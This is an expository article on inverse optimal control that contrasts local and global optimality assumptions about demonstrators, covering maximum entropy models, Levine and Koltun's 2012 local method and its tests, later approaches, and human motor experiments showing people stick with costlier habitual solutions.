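# Local and global optimality assumptions about demonstrators in continuous inverse optimal control

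## How costs are inferred from movement, and what local and global optimality mean

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for inferring, from recorded movements, the cost that a person, animal or robot was minimising when it moved. The cost is a number assigned to each possible movement, and it might combine muscular effort, jerkiness and the danger of hitting something. Machine learning researchers usually call these methods inverse reinforcement learning, and they tend to write of maximising a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Movement scientists want the cost because it would help explain why people move as they do, and roboticists want it because it carries over to situations that nobody demonstrated. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot learning to drive across a city. The robot copes better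 with an unfamiliar junction if it has learned that good routes use fast roads with few stop signs than if it has memorised an expert's turns.

All of these methods need an assumption about how good the recorded movements were. The movements might have been the best possible, the best among similar movements, or merely better than chance. Analysing the same recordings under different assumptions can produce different costs.

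### A hand reaching round a cup

A person at a desk reaches for a phone with a cup in the way. At each time step t, the arm's state x(t) consists of the angles and angular velocities of the shoulder and elbow, and the control u(t) consists of the torques the muscles apply at those joints. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and controls. The arm's dynamics, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), determine the next state from the current state and control, so many sequences are physically impossible. A trajectory is feasible if it obeys the dynamics, keeps the joints within their range and ends with the hand at the phone.

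A cost feature is a measurable quantity of a trajectory that the mover may care about. For arm movements, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, including squared joint acceleration, squared joint torque and the squared rate of torque change, each summed over the movement. An older candidate is squared jerk, where jerk is the third derivative of position. *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures* (Katayama, 2025) recounts that minimising squared jerk reproduces the nearly straight hand paths and bell-shaped speed curves of ordinary reaching. For obstacles such as the cup, *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses a feature that is zero outside a margin around the obstacle and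 quadratic inside it.

The cost is then usually a weighted sum of the features:

C(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + … + w_KΦ_K(τ)

Each Φ is a feature, and its weight w expresses how much the mover cares about that feature relative to the others. Finding the lowest-cost feasible trajectory for known weights is the forward problem, which optimal control ordinarily solves. The weights are usually unknown, but occasionally an experimenter can set part of the cost. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, people earned a reward for touching a target on a screen and were penalized for hitting an unseen obstacle on the way.

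### Running the problem backwards

The inverse problem is to find which weights would make demonstrations, meaning recorded trajectories, optimal or nearly so. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early form of it, asking which quadratic costs make a given linear feedback rule optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the problem to machine learning and characterised the set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal.

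*Choosing Actions* describes an experiment by Rosenbaum and colleagues that gives an example of an inferred cost. People walked past a table on its left or right side and reached with the hand nearer the table, so a shorter walk sometimes meant a longer reach. From how often people went left, the experimenters estimated that a metre of reaching cost as much as 10.3 metres of walking for the right hand and 12.3 for the left. This inferred cost has two features, walking distance and reaching distance, and one ratio of their weights for each hand.

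Optimality alone may not identify the demonstrator's cost. Setting all weights to zero gives every trajectory the same cost, so every trajectory is optimal and the zero weights "explain" any demonstration. Multiplying a cost by a positive number doesn't change which trajectory is optimal, so optimality alone can reveal only the ratios between weights. Costs with different shapes can also share an optimum. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) points out that doing nothing is the best action whether the cost of an action a is a² or a⁴.

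To get further, an analyst has to say what the demonstration was better than. Let τ* be the demonstration. If it was at least as good as some alternative τ, then C(τ*) ≤ C(τ), or in terms of weights

w · (Φ(τ) − Φ(τ*)) ≥ 0.

Each alternative supplies one such inequality and may rule out some weights. Making an assumption about the demonstrator (whoever or whatever made the movement) therefore largely means choosing which alternatives to include. Including all of them provides the most information, but for a real movement, no useful weights may satisfy every inequality. For example, if a slightly clumsy reach used more effort, more jerk and more of every other feature than some alternative did, the only non-negative weights that satisfy the inequality are all zeros, which leaves no usable estimate of the costs.

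### Two valleys

A trajectory τ* is globally optimal if its cost C satisfies C(τ*) ≤ C(τ) for every feasible trajectory τ. It is locally optimal if this holds for every feasible trajectory close to it, though a very different trajectory may have a lower cost.

We can picture all the possible reaches in the cup example as a landscape whose height is the cost. Reaches that pass the cup on the near side form one valley. Bending the path away from the cup lowers the collision penalty but adds length and effort, and the valley is lowest where bending further would add more cost than it saves. Reaches on the far side form a second valley, with a somewhat higher floor because the arm has to stretch. Between the valleys is a ridge of reaches that knock the cup over. The bottom of the near valley is the global optimum, while the bottom of the far valley is only a local optimum. A person at the bottom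 of the far valley who improves the reach by small adjustments won't find the better one, because every small adjustment from there raises the cost.

Computer planners get stuck in the same way. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, a 2026 survey, notes that the trajectory a gradient-based planner returns depends on the path it starts from. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) constructs a cavity that a planner can escape only by making a large change to its path that temporarily raises the cost, and shows a standard local method failing to escape.

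What a demonstration reveals about costs depends on whether it is assumed to be locally or globally optimal. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, describe a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. The turns are good evidence of how the driver weighs comfort against speed, but it would be a mistake to treat the route as the best available. Assuming only local optimality avoids this mistake. It is also a weaker assumption, since every global optimum is also a local one, so it admits more demonstrations. However, it provides less information about the costs, because it doesn't imply that the demonstration is at least as good as distant alternatives. Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, writes that neglecting global optimality limits the practicality of the approach in many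 complex tasks. Both points hold, and which one matters more depends on whether the demonstrator actually compared distant alternatives.

### When the two coincide, and why they often do not

In a convex problem, every local optimum is also global, so it makes no difference which kind of optimality is assumed. A problem is convex if any blend of two feasible trajectories is also feasible and costs no more than the same blend of their two costs. Suppose τ is a local optimum of such a problem and another feasible trajectory σ has a lower cost. Blending a small fraction ε of σ into τ gives a feasible trajectory that costs at most (1 − ε)C(τ) + εC(σ), which is less than C(τ). Making ε small enough brings this cheaper trajectory as close to τ as we like, which contradicts the assumption that τ is a local optimum.

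Movement problems often fail this test. Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization*, call obstacles the source of many textbook examples of nonconvexity. For example, the reach halfway between one that passes the cup on the left and one that passes it on the right goes through the cup. According to *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024), M obstacles on a plane can create 2^M classes of paths that do not wind around any obstacle (1,024 classes for ten obstacles), and each class may contain several local optima.

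Joint geometry is a less obvious cause. An arm with two links, each one unit long, can reach a target at (1, 1) with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, or with the shoulder at 90° and the elbow at −90°. Averaging the two postures puts the shoulder at 45° and straightens the elbow, so the tip overshoots to about (1.41, 1.41). A human elbow bends only one way, so a person reaching in a plane can't use both postures, but many robot arms can.

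Ground contact also divides the possible movements into distinct options. *Human locomotion over obstacles reveals real-time prediction of energy expenditure* describes people crossing a hole while walking. They could step over it or step down into it and up the other side, and only the second puts a foot on the bottom.

A global optimum can sometimes be found even when the problem is nonconvex. Marcucci and colleagues divide the free space into convex regions and choose a sequence of regions together with the path through them. The general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every instance is unlikely, but in most of their practical cases one convex optimization and a quick rounding step found a globally optimal path. An analyst can therefore sometimes check whether a lower-cost path than the demonstrated one existed, but this does not show whether the demonstrator knew of it.

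### The maximum entropy model

Few demonstrations are perfectly optimal even within their own valley, so most modern methods replace the strict inequalities with probabilities. The standard choice comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who developed it to learn route preferences from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. With cost in place of their reward, the model is

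p(τ) = exp(−C(τ)) / Z,  Z = ∫ exp(−C(τ′)) dτ′.

Under the maximum entropy model, trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. The model is named for using the one with the greatest entropy, which builds in no preference beyond those averages.

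Z is the partition function. It makes the probabilities add up to one, and it also carries the assumption about the demonstrator. Dividing through by exp(−C(τ*)) shows how:

p(τ*) = 1 / ∫ exp(C(τ*) − C(τ)) dτ.

Every feasible trajectory contributes to the integral, and those with lower cost than the demonstration contribute most. A region of low-cost trajectories far from the demonstration lowers the demonstration's probability as much as an equally wide region of equally low cost nearby. The model therefore assumes that the demonstrator, though imperfect, chooses among all trajectories at once and favours those with lower cost.

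Fitting chooses the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The slope of log p(τ*) with respect to a weight is the average of that feature over the model's trajectories, minus its value in the demonstration. If the model's typical reach comes closer to the cup than the recorded one did, the fit raises the weight on closeness, and it stops when the model's average matches that of the demonstrations. Setting every weight to zero is no longer a good solution, because it makes all trajectories equally likely and so predicts the data badly. The overall scale of the weights also matters. Suppose the best near-side reach has cost 2 and the best far-side reach has cost 3, and, for simplicity, that the valleys are equally wide and nothing else matters. The model then puts 73% of reaches on the near side. Doubling both costs raises this to 88%. Scaling up all the weights therefore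 describes a person who acts more consistently on the same preferences, since the ratios between the weights don't change.

Now suppose the assumption is wrong. In the same invented example, the person learned the far-side reach first and still uses it nine times in ten. If both costs are fitted freely, the far side's cost will come out lower than the other's by ln 9, about 2.2, when it is actually 1 higher. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the person prefers long reaches.

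The partition function Z is hard to compute. If each state variable is divided into 100 steps, a two-joint arm with two angles and two velocities has 100 million states, and a seven-joint arm has 10²⁸. Levine and Koltun note that the exact calculation grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the partition function the main computational challenge of the approach. The draft textbook chapter *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* covers an easy exception, linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, where the distribution is exactly Gaussian. A Gaussian has a single peak, so the cost has no second local minimum in this case.

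All other methods approximate the comparison with alternative trajectories, which can implicitly change the optimality assumption. Even Ziebart and colleagues, whose road map was finite, gained speed by comparing each taxi route with a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. Other methods replace the integral with a sum over sampled trajectories. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti warn that a trajectory missing from the sample may then be more probable under the fitted cost than the demonstration, and that samples drawn close to the demonstration may represent the rest of the space poorly. If all the samples pass the cup on the demonstrated side, the comparison is local in practice, even if the formula was written for a global one. Levine and Koltun explicitly restrict the comparison to trajectories near the demonstration by using the Laplace approximation, which replaces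 the distribution with a Gaussian fitted at the demonstration.

### Four ways of falling short

"Suboptimal" covers several different conditions, which show up differently in the data. For example, a person who always reaches around the far side of the cup, smoothly and without wasted effort, is at a local optimum but not the global one. The reach looks suboptimal only when compared with a better one that the person never makes.

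Some demonstrators use several solutions to the same task. *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* reports that walkers with equal room on both sides of an obstacle, and a target straight behind it, had an 80% probability of passing on the right. The maximum entropy model can represent this split, but it has to attribute the proportions to cost or to the width of the cost valleys, even though the real reason might be habit. The same walkers took the longer way around when the shorter one left a narrow but safe gap. This looks suboptimal if distance is the only feature, but it may be the best available choice once clearance is included, so a missing feature can make a demonstrator look worse than they are.

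Execution noise occurs when a person plans the lowest-cost reach but their muscles produce a slightly different movement each time. A maximum entropy fit attributes this variation to choice, so it can underestimate how much the person cares about hand position in the directions in which the hand happens to wobble. An unskilled demonstrator, by contrast, plans poorly. Their trajectory is not even a local minimum of the cost, so a small change would have improved it.

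A single recording is rarely enough to tell which of these is present, and they can occur together. Repetition helps a little, because averaging many reaches on the same side of the cup comes close to recovering the plan if execution noise has no consistent bias. But averaging a novice's reaches may only give a more accurate estimate of a poor plan. If someone alternates between the two sides, the average path passes through the cup.

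## Learning from paths that are only locally best: the 2012 navigation and driving tests

In 2012, Levine and Koltun avoided computing the partition function by approximating it using only the slope and curvature of the cost at the demonstration. They then tested whether the inferred costs were still right when the demonstrator's path was locally but not globally optimal.

### A likelihood made of slope and curvature

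If the starting state is known and the dynamics are deterministic, the controls determine the whole trajectory. The cost is then a function C(u) of one long vector u, which lists every control at every time step and has n entries. For a small change d to the demonstrated controls, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

C(u + d) ≈ C(u) + g'd + ½ d'Hd.

Here g is the slope (the vector of first derivatives), H is the curvature matrix (the second derivatives), and a prime marks a transposed vector. Putting this expansion into the partition function turns it into a Gaussian integral with an exact solution:

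Z ≈ exp(−C(u)) · exp(½ g'H⁻¹g) · (2π)^(n/2) · |H|^(−1/2),

where |H| is the determinant of H. Dividing exp(−C(u)) by Z cancels the demonstration's own cost, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(u) ≈ −½ g'H⁻¹g + ½ log |H| − (n/2) log 2π.

Fitting means finding the weights that make this sum, added up over all demonstrations, as large as possible.

The slope term, −½ g'H⁻¹g, is zero when the slope is zero and negative otherwise. Its size is how much the demonstrator could have lowered the cost by moving to the minimum of the fitted quadratic. The curvature term, ½ log |H|, is larger when the cost curves upward more sharply around the demonstration. Few nearby paths then have almost as low a cost, so the demonstration gets a larger share of the probability. Without the curvature term, the fit could remove any slope by shrinking all the weights to zero.

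An invented example illustrates the two terms. Suppose a reach past the cup can vary only in how far it bends away, by u centimetres. Bending costs w₁u², and clearance of less than 3 cm costs w₂(3 − u)². If a person bends by 2 cm, the slope of the total cost there is 4w₁ − 2w₂, which is zero when w₂ is twice w₁. So a single reach gives the ratio of the weights without any reference to the far side of the cup. It doesn't give their scale, because the curvature 2(w₁ + w₂) and the likelihood keep growing as both weights rise together. If the bend instead varies from reach to reach around 2 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the best-fitting curvature is 1/0.5² = 4, so w₁ is 2/3 and w₂ is 4/3.

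The calculation stays manageable in high dimensions because it uses only the region around the demonstrated path. Computing it directly takes time that grows with the cube of the path length. Levine and Koltun reduced this to linear growth by treating the dynamics as linear around the demonstration, and they found that the exact and linearized versions gave similar results. Their project page corrects an indexing error in the published equations for this step. They also built a nonlinear variant, in which the cost is a flexible function of the features instead of a weighted sum.

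### What the formula presupposes

The approximation is reliable for a demonstration near the bottom of a valley, where the curvature is positive in every direction and the demonstrator's variation is small beside the valley's width. The invented cost

C(u) = b(u² − 1)², with b > 0,

shows what happens otherwise. It has two equally deep valleys, at u = −1 and u = 1, and a ridge between them at u = 0. Its slope is 4bu(u² − 1) and its curvature is 4b(3u² − 1). Between about −0.58 and 0.58 the curvature is negative, so its logarithm, and with it the likelihood, is undefined.

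The approximation becomes inaccurate well before that point. At u = 0.9, the slope term gives a possible saving of 0.041b, close to the true 0.036b. At u = 0.7, it gives 0.54b, about twice the true 0.26b. If people chose u with probability proportional to exp(−C), about 27% of their choices would fall in the undefined region for b = 1, and about 0.3% for b = 10.

Undefined likelihoods also make it hard to start the fit, because an arbitrary initial set of weights will often give negative curvature at some demonstration. Levine and Koltun therefore added an artificial feature with zero slope and the same positive curvature in every direction. They double its weight until the total curvature is positive in every direction at every demonstration, then optimize all the weights together while gradually reducing the artificial one to zero. Reducing it too quickly made the calculation unstable.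 They used the augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of problems with an adjustable penalty on the artificial weight and multiplies that penalty by ten whenever the weight has not fallen.

The artificial weight ends at zero, so it doesn't bias the final cost, but it doesn't relax the requirement of positive curvature either. In the two-valley example, take a single demonstration at u = 0.5, on the flank of the ridge. The curvature there is −b, so no positive b meets the requirement. If b may be negative, the likelihood is highest at b ≈ −0.44, which inverts the cost and puts a valley where the ridge was. The analyst would conclude that the demonstrator preferred the middle. The fitted cost would also fall without limit as u moves above 1 or below −1, which a calculation confined to the neighbourhood of 0.5 cannot detect.

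The features must also be differentiable. Levine and Koltun note that the derivatives can be computed numerically instead of from formulas, but that the method works poorly with features that have jumps. For example, an all-or-nothing penalty for touching the cup has zero slope and curvature on either side of contact, so it contributes nothing to the likelihood of a reach that misses the cup.

Finally, the fit requires that no physical limit is holding the demonstrator back. Suppose a driver in a hurry has the accelerator pressed to the floor. More throttle would lower the cost, so the slope of the cost isn't flat, even though the driver is doing the best that the car allows. A fit that ignores the limit will flatten the slope by understating how much the driver cares about speed. Methods based on the KKT conditions, the equations that a constrained optimum satisfies, avoid this by letting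 each active limit account for some of the slope, but it is difficult to tell which limits were active. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that a noisy measurement has zero probability of landing exactly on a limit. The usual rule for identifying active limits, applied literally, therefore treats every limit as inactive, which can cause large errors.

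### The navigation test

Levine and Koltun's main test of local optimality was a simulated task of moving across a plane in continuous steps. The true reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits, and it included a penalty on the square of each step's length. The learning algorithms received the squared step length and 25 Gaussian features, which are smooth bumps centred on an evenly spaced grid.

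The experimenters produced two kinds of demonstration from the same true cost. They found the globally optimal ones by searching a discretized version of the plane. To get locally optimal ones, they started from random controls and improved them until no small change lowered the cost, which could leave a path on the wrong side of a hill. They varied the number of demonstrations and repeated each test eight times with new random starting points.

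The researchers tested each learned cost from 32 starting points that were not in the training data. From each point, they found one globally optimal path under the learned cost and another under the true cost. The score was how much higher the first path's true cost was than the second's. An algorithm that merely reproduced the demonstrators' poor routes would therefore score badly.

Both variants of the local method converged to the correct behaviour with either kind of demonstration, and the linear variant needed fewer demonstrations. Maximum entropy learning on a grid, the approach of Ziebart and colleagues, did not converge to it when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun report that more demonstrations did not fix this. That is expected if the algorithm treats every detour as evidence that the direct route was worse, because more detours then reinforce the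 mistake.

The grid-based baseline suffered from discretization error, which the local method avoided, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of their optimality assumptions. Comparing the baseline's own results across the two conditions is more informative, because it used a grid in both and had an additional failure when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. A third algorithm, which learned long-run values instead of costs, generalized poorly to parts of the plane that the demonstrations had not covered, even though it received the true weight on step length.

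A path on the wrong side of a hill can reveal the cost of the right side because the same 26 feature weights determine the cost of every path. A weight learned in one place therefore applies everywhere. A ten-step path, for example, has 20 control entries. If the path is locally optimal, the slope of the cost must be zero in each entry, which gives 20 conditions on the 26 weights. Paths from other starting points cross other parts of the plane and give conditions on other weights. Once the fit has recovered all the hills, a global search can find a route that no demonstrator took.

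This works only where some demonstration passes close enough. The slope of a Gaussian bump is about 450 times smaller at four standard deviations from its centre than at one, so a hill that far from every path barely affects them. The test was also favourable in other ways. The grid of bumps could represent the true cost well, and an optimizer had brought each locally optimal path to a local minimum of that cost. The results show that the method can recover a global cost from demonstrators stuck in local optima, provided that they are otherwise skilled and the analyst has the right features.

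A test on a simulated robot arm left out such features. When the algorithms were given just the position of the arm's tip, only the nonlinear variant of the local method could learn a two-link arm's cost function. The demonstrations were globally optimal, so this test concerned the features and the dimension of the problem. The grid-based baseline was intractable beyond two links, while the local methods handled longer arms with little loss of quality.

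### Driving demonstrations

For the last test, people demonstrated three driving styles in a simulated car with continuous steering, throttle and brakes. The aggressive driver cut off other cars, the evasive driver went fast but kept clear of them, and the tailgater followed close behind them. The nonlinear variant learned from sixteen 13-second examples. Its features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and Gaussians around the front, back and sides of other cars.

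No one knows a human driver's true cost function, so Levine and Koltun compared summary statistics of paths generated from the learned cost functions with those of held-out human drives that began in the same states. The times are those spent within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Path | Average speed (km/h) | Time behind (s) | Time in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
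| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun describe the statistics as similar, and for the aggressive driver they are. But the learned tailgater drove 15% more slowly than the human one, and it never spent time just in front of another car, while the human spent seven seconds there. Perhaps the human sometimes overtook, or was less intent on tailgating than the learned cost function implies, but we can't tell which from the averages. The table shows that the method can produce recognizable driving styles from human data. It doesn't test the assumption of local optimality, because nobody knows whether the human drives were globally optimal and no other algorithm learned from them.

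A later comparison on real traffic was less favourable to the 2012 method. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares several algorithms trained on recordings of cars at roundabouts, including the 2012 method and a new one that estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories. For cars driving freely, the two predicted held-out paths about equally well, with average errors of 0.23 m for the 2012 method and 0.21 m for the sampling method. For cars merging into traffic, the average error was 0.14 m for the 2012 method and 0.066 m for the sampling method.

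One possible reason for the larger gap is that a merging driver can either yield or go first, and the sampler covered both decisions while a local approximation covers only the one the driver took. Wu and colleagues did not isolate this cause, and the methods differed in other ways. They also found that the local method's training was sensitive to noise in the data and to the choice of features, with numerical problems in the curvature matrix when the data were too noisy or the features poorly chosen. The two-valley example predicts this kind of failure, but the developers of a rival method ran the comparison.

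### Is local optimality a weaker assumption?

Levine and Koltun write that assuming local optimization is "strictly less restrictive" than assuming global optimality. This is true of exactly optimal trajectories, but their formula requires more than local optimality, and some global optima don't satisfy it. One is the hurried driver at full throttle, where the cost still has a nonzero slope at the throttle limit. Another is the minimum of the cost u⁴ at zero, where the curvature is also zero, so the formula's curvature term falls to minus infinity.

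The local formula is also less tolerant of poor demonstrations than the exact maximum entropy model, which gives every feasible trajectory some probability. In the two-valley example, a demonstration at u = 0.5 has an exact likelihood for any positive b but no local likelihood. So the claim is right about demonstrators who are trapped in a valley but move well within it, and it does not extend to clumsy ones.

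The local formula can also miss part of the cost. Suppose that passing the cup on the far side briefly blocks a person's view of the phone, which adds a fixed amount to the cost of every such reach. This amount is constant within either valley, so it has no slope or curvature and drops out of the local likelihood. Even a thousand reaches on the near side would leave its weight undetermined. Under the global assumption, each of those reaches would be evidence that the far side costs more. The exchange rate between walking and reaching in the table experiment came entirely from choices of this kind, which a local fit discards.

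Levine and Koltun's method always treats demonstrations as only locally optimal. They concede that methods assuming global optimality can learn more from each example when that assumption is true.

An analyst can also make an assumption between local and global optimality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) starts from a condition that requires a globally optimal demonstrator, but relaxes it for experiments in which a subject pursues a series of subgoals. The analyst cuts the demonstration into segments and infers a separate reward for each, assuming the behaviour was optimal only among the states visited in that segment. This requires a sensible way to choose the cuts, and the resulting rewards may conflict.

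### Later methods that rely on local optimality

The local likelihood made it possible to infer costs for bodies too complicated for a grid. Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, applied it to motion capture of a person running, using a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. They then optimized new movements under the learned cost. With this cost, the humanoid recovered from a 5,000-newton sideways push lasting a tenth of a second by taking a large sidestep. A simpler cost that penalized departures from the recorded run produced an implausible slide with very large torques. On rough terrain, both costs did reasonably well.

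Park and Levine also optimized a hand-designed cost for balance, forward speed and low torque, which produced an unstable, tumbling gait. They suggest that the learned cost helps a local optimizer avoid poor local optima, though they call this evidence preliminary. This is plausible because the likelihood favours costs that rise steeply away from the demonstration. But it makes the weights harder to interpret, since terms that help an optimizer may not reflect anything the runner cared about. For example, the learned cost pulls the feet towards targets that are often several metres above the ground, and it heavily penalizes departures from the recorded arm swing.

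*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) describes a method that is local in time, because at each step of a task it considers only the next K steps. The algorithm samples many K-step control sequences and gives more weight to those with lower cost under the current estimate. It then adjusts the cost so that the weighted samples better match what the expert did over the same K steps. After carrying out the first control of the plan, it moves on one step and repeats. The samples can spread widely, so the comparison need not stay around one local minimum of the cost, but it leaves out whatever happens after K steps.

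Xu and colleagues measured the effect of K on a simulated one-legged hopper in a 1,000-step task where the expert scored about 3,220. With K = 5, the algorithm improved quickly and then stalled at about 1,100. With K = 20 it reached 3,072, and with K = 100 it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten times as much simulated experience to pass 3,000. Looking 20 steps ahead was nearly enough for hopping, a rhythmic movement. A task in which an early mistake lowers the score only much later would presumably need a longer horizon.

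The algorithm also models execution noise by assuming that the expert's actual controls differ from the intended ones by Gaussian errors. With strong noise on the hopper's controls, the algorithm achieved 96% of the expert's score, compared with 43% for f-IRL, the strongest alternative tested. Without noise, the two performed about equally. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real human errors may have more structure than Gaussian noise.

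They also proved that if the mismatch at every step is below some bound, the difference between the states visited by the learner and by the expert grows at most linearly with the length of the task. The theorem concerns behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that the learned cost is the expert's. It is also weak for long tasks. The difference it limits can never exceed 1, so for 1,000 steps the theorem is informative only if the mismatch at each step is below a few millionths. Xu and colleagues warn that local optimization may make the learned cost depend on the optimizer used to learn it, and they leave open whether the cost would work with a different one.

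In 2025, Mehrdad and colleagues moved beyond comparing the demonstration only with nearby trajectories. Their algorithm repeatedly solves for the best trajectory under its current cost estimate and uses the result as the alternative that the demonstration should beat. Early estimates are poor, so early alternatives can lie far from the demonstration. In simulations of a point moving among obstacles, the algorithm converged after six rounds with one obstacle and after two rounds with four or five. Two methods that sampled near the demonstration did worse, although Mehrdad and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicting features and to the way one method scaled its weights. The new algorithm's solver is gradient-based, so it can also miss distant minima.

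Other recent work also assumes local optimality and uses it to infer constraints. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track points on objects in videos of tasks such as picking up, turning and inserting a hammer. They then look for cost weights and constraints under which the recorded motion would be approximately locally optimal. Their criterion comes from the KKT conditions. Unlike the 2012 formula, it allows for active limits, but it uses only slopes. In the two-valley example, a demonstration at the top of the ridge, where the slope is zero, would satisfy such a criterion just as well as one at the bottom of a valley.

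*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) relies more heavily on the assumption of local optimality. Its main method takes the cost as known and the constraints as unknown, and uses a learned dynamics model to generate lower-cost trajectories near each demonstration. A locally optimal demonstrator would have taken one of these trajectories if the constraints allowed it, so the method treats them as evidence of a constraint. This lets it learn constraints without unsafe demonstrations. But the inference holds only if the demonstrator was locally optimal. If the demonstrator missed a safe, lower-cost path through clumsiness, the method may learn an obstacle that isn't there.

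## People who stay with a costlier solution: the wrist vibration experiment

The trapped demonstrators in Levine and Koltun's navigation test were simulated. It is harder to find out whether people get stuck too, because nobody knows a person's true cost function. Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010), in *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*, avoided this problem with a task that had two solutions, one of which took far more effort without being more accurate. People who had already used the lower-effort solution kept using the higher-effort one if they had used it most recently, though they reduced their effort within that solution.

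### Two ways to steady a wrist

The task resembles holding a full glass of water while something shakes the arm. A person can stiffen the arm so that the hand hardly moves, or relax it so that the hand moves further but more gently. In the experiment, a motor bent people's wrists back and forth 4 to 6.5 times a second, and they had to keep the swing within 3 degrees, using a bar on a screen as a guide. The vibration was too fast for people to push back against each swing, but they could control co-contraction, the tensing of opposing muscles at the same time. Electrodes over two wrist muscles measured co-contraction as a percentage of each person's maximum.

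The motor was strong enough to move even a stiff wrist as programmed. A computer set the size of the swing from the measured co-contraction, using a formula that kept the swing within the limit only when co-contraction was in a low band or a high band. Ganesh and colleagues made the two bands about equally wide and the swings in them about equally small. Any cost that rises with both swing and effort therefore has its global minimum in the low band and another local minimum in the high band. In the first version of the task, the two solutions differed in effort by roughly 40 percentage points.

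Each trial lasted 110 seconds, while the vibration gradually slowed. In free trials, people saw only the size of the swing. In forced trials, they also saw their co-contraction for the first five seconds and had to match a target of 30% or 70%, which placed them in one of the bands. After that, they could do as they liked. After a practice trial, people did three free trials, three forced trials starting in the band they hadn't chosen, three free trials, three forced trials starting in the original band, and three more free trials. Five people did this with the first version of the task, and ten did it with a tapering version, in which the bands moved closer together as the trial went on. Another five did a follow-up with free trials only.

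In the first version, all five people stayed in whichever band they had last been forced into. Because of the trial order, each person had one set of free trials in the high band after experiencing the low band, and none of them returned to the low band.

The people in the tapering version also repeated the forced solution in their free trials. During the forced trials, they tended to start in the assigned band and then, as the gap narrowed, jump back to the band they had used in the preceding free trials. Three people jumped down and seven jumped up, even though a jump briefly increased the swing and an upward jump also took more effort. They then repeated the jump in the next free trials, at about the same vibration frequency.

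Within a band, people did reduce their effort, accepting a slightly larger swing in exchange. As the vibration slowed, they could have kept the swing constant while reducing their co-contraction by 0.118% of maximum per second, but after the first 30 seconds they reduced it by an average of 0.252% per second. Over the remaining 80 seconds, the difference adds up to about 11 percentage points. Some of this may have been involuntary, because the activity of relaxed muscles also changed with vibration frequency, by up to about 10 points across the whole range. That is at most 0.09% per second, which is less than the 0.134% difference between the two rates.

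People seemed unaware of the pattern. Eight of the ten in the tapering version reported no strategy beyond keeping the wrist within the target. The other two said they had tried to hold their co-contraction constant, though it varied as much as everyone else's. In the follow-up, people had apparently learned a level of co-contraction for each frequency. When the vibration suddenly returned to an earlier frequency, they went back to the level they had used at that frequency, even if their current level would have worked.

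### Habits that no ridge protects

*Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) tested whether people would change the mix of muscles they used when one muscle became useless or unreliable. People pushed with the wrist to move a cursor to 16 targets arranged in a circle. A computer calculated the cursor's position from the activity of five wrist muscles, so the experimenters could change a muscle's effect on the cursor without touching the muscle.

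The experimenters set the effect of one muscle to zero for six people. An efficient controller would have stopped using that muscle, but its activity rose to 2.87 times the original level and stayed there through 768 trials, about an hour and a half. People hit the targets by pushing harder and in different directions, while using their habitual muscle pattern for each push. In a second test, the experimenters made one muscle noisy, with errors that grew with its activity. People used that muscle as much as before, even though the noise made the cursor hard to control.

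The simulated changes conflicted with what people felt in their wrists, which might have prevented them from adapting. De Rugy and colleagues therefore weakened a real muscle by stimulating it electrically while stretching it. A model that minimised the sum of squared muscle activities predicted that people would use this muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much. To test whether people were unable to produce the efficient patterns, the experimenters had them turn the forearm one way while the computer applied the muscle actions of the opposite posture. People routinely produce suitable patterns when the forearm is in that opposite posture, but they still stayed closer to their habitual patterns for the posture they were actually in.

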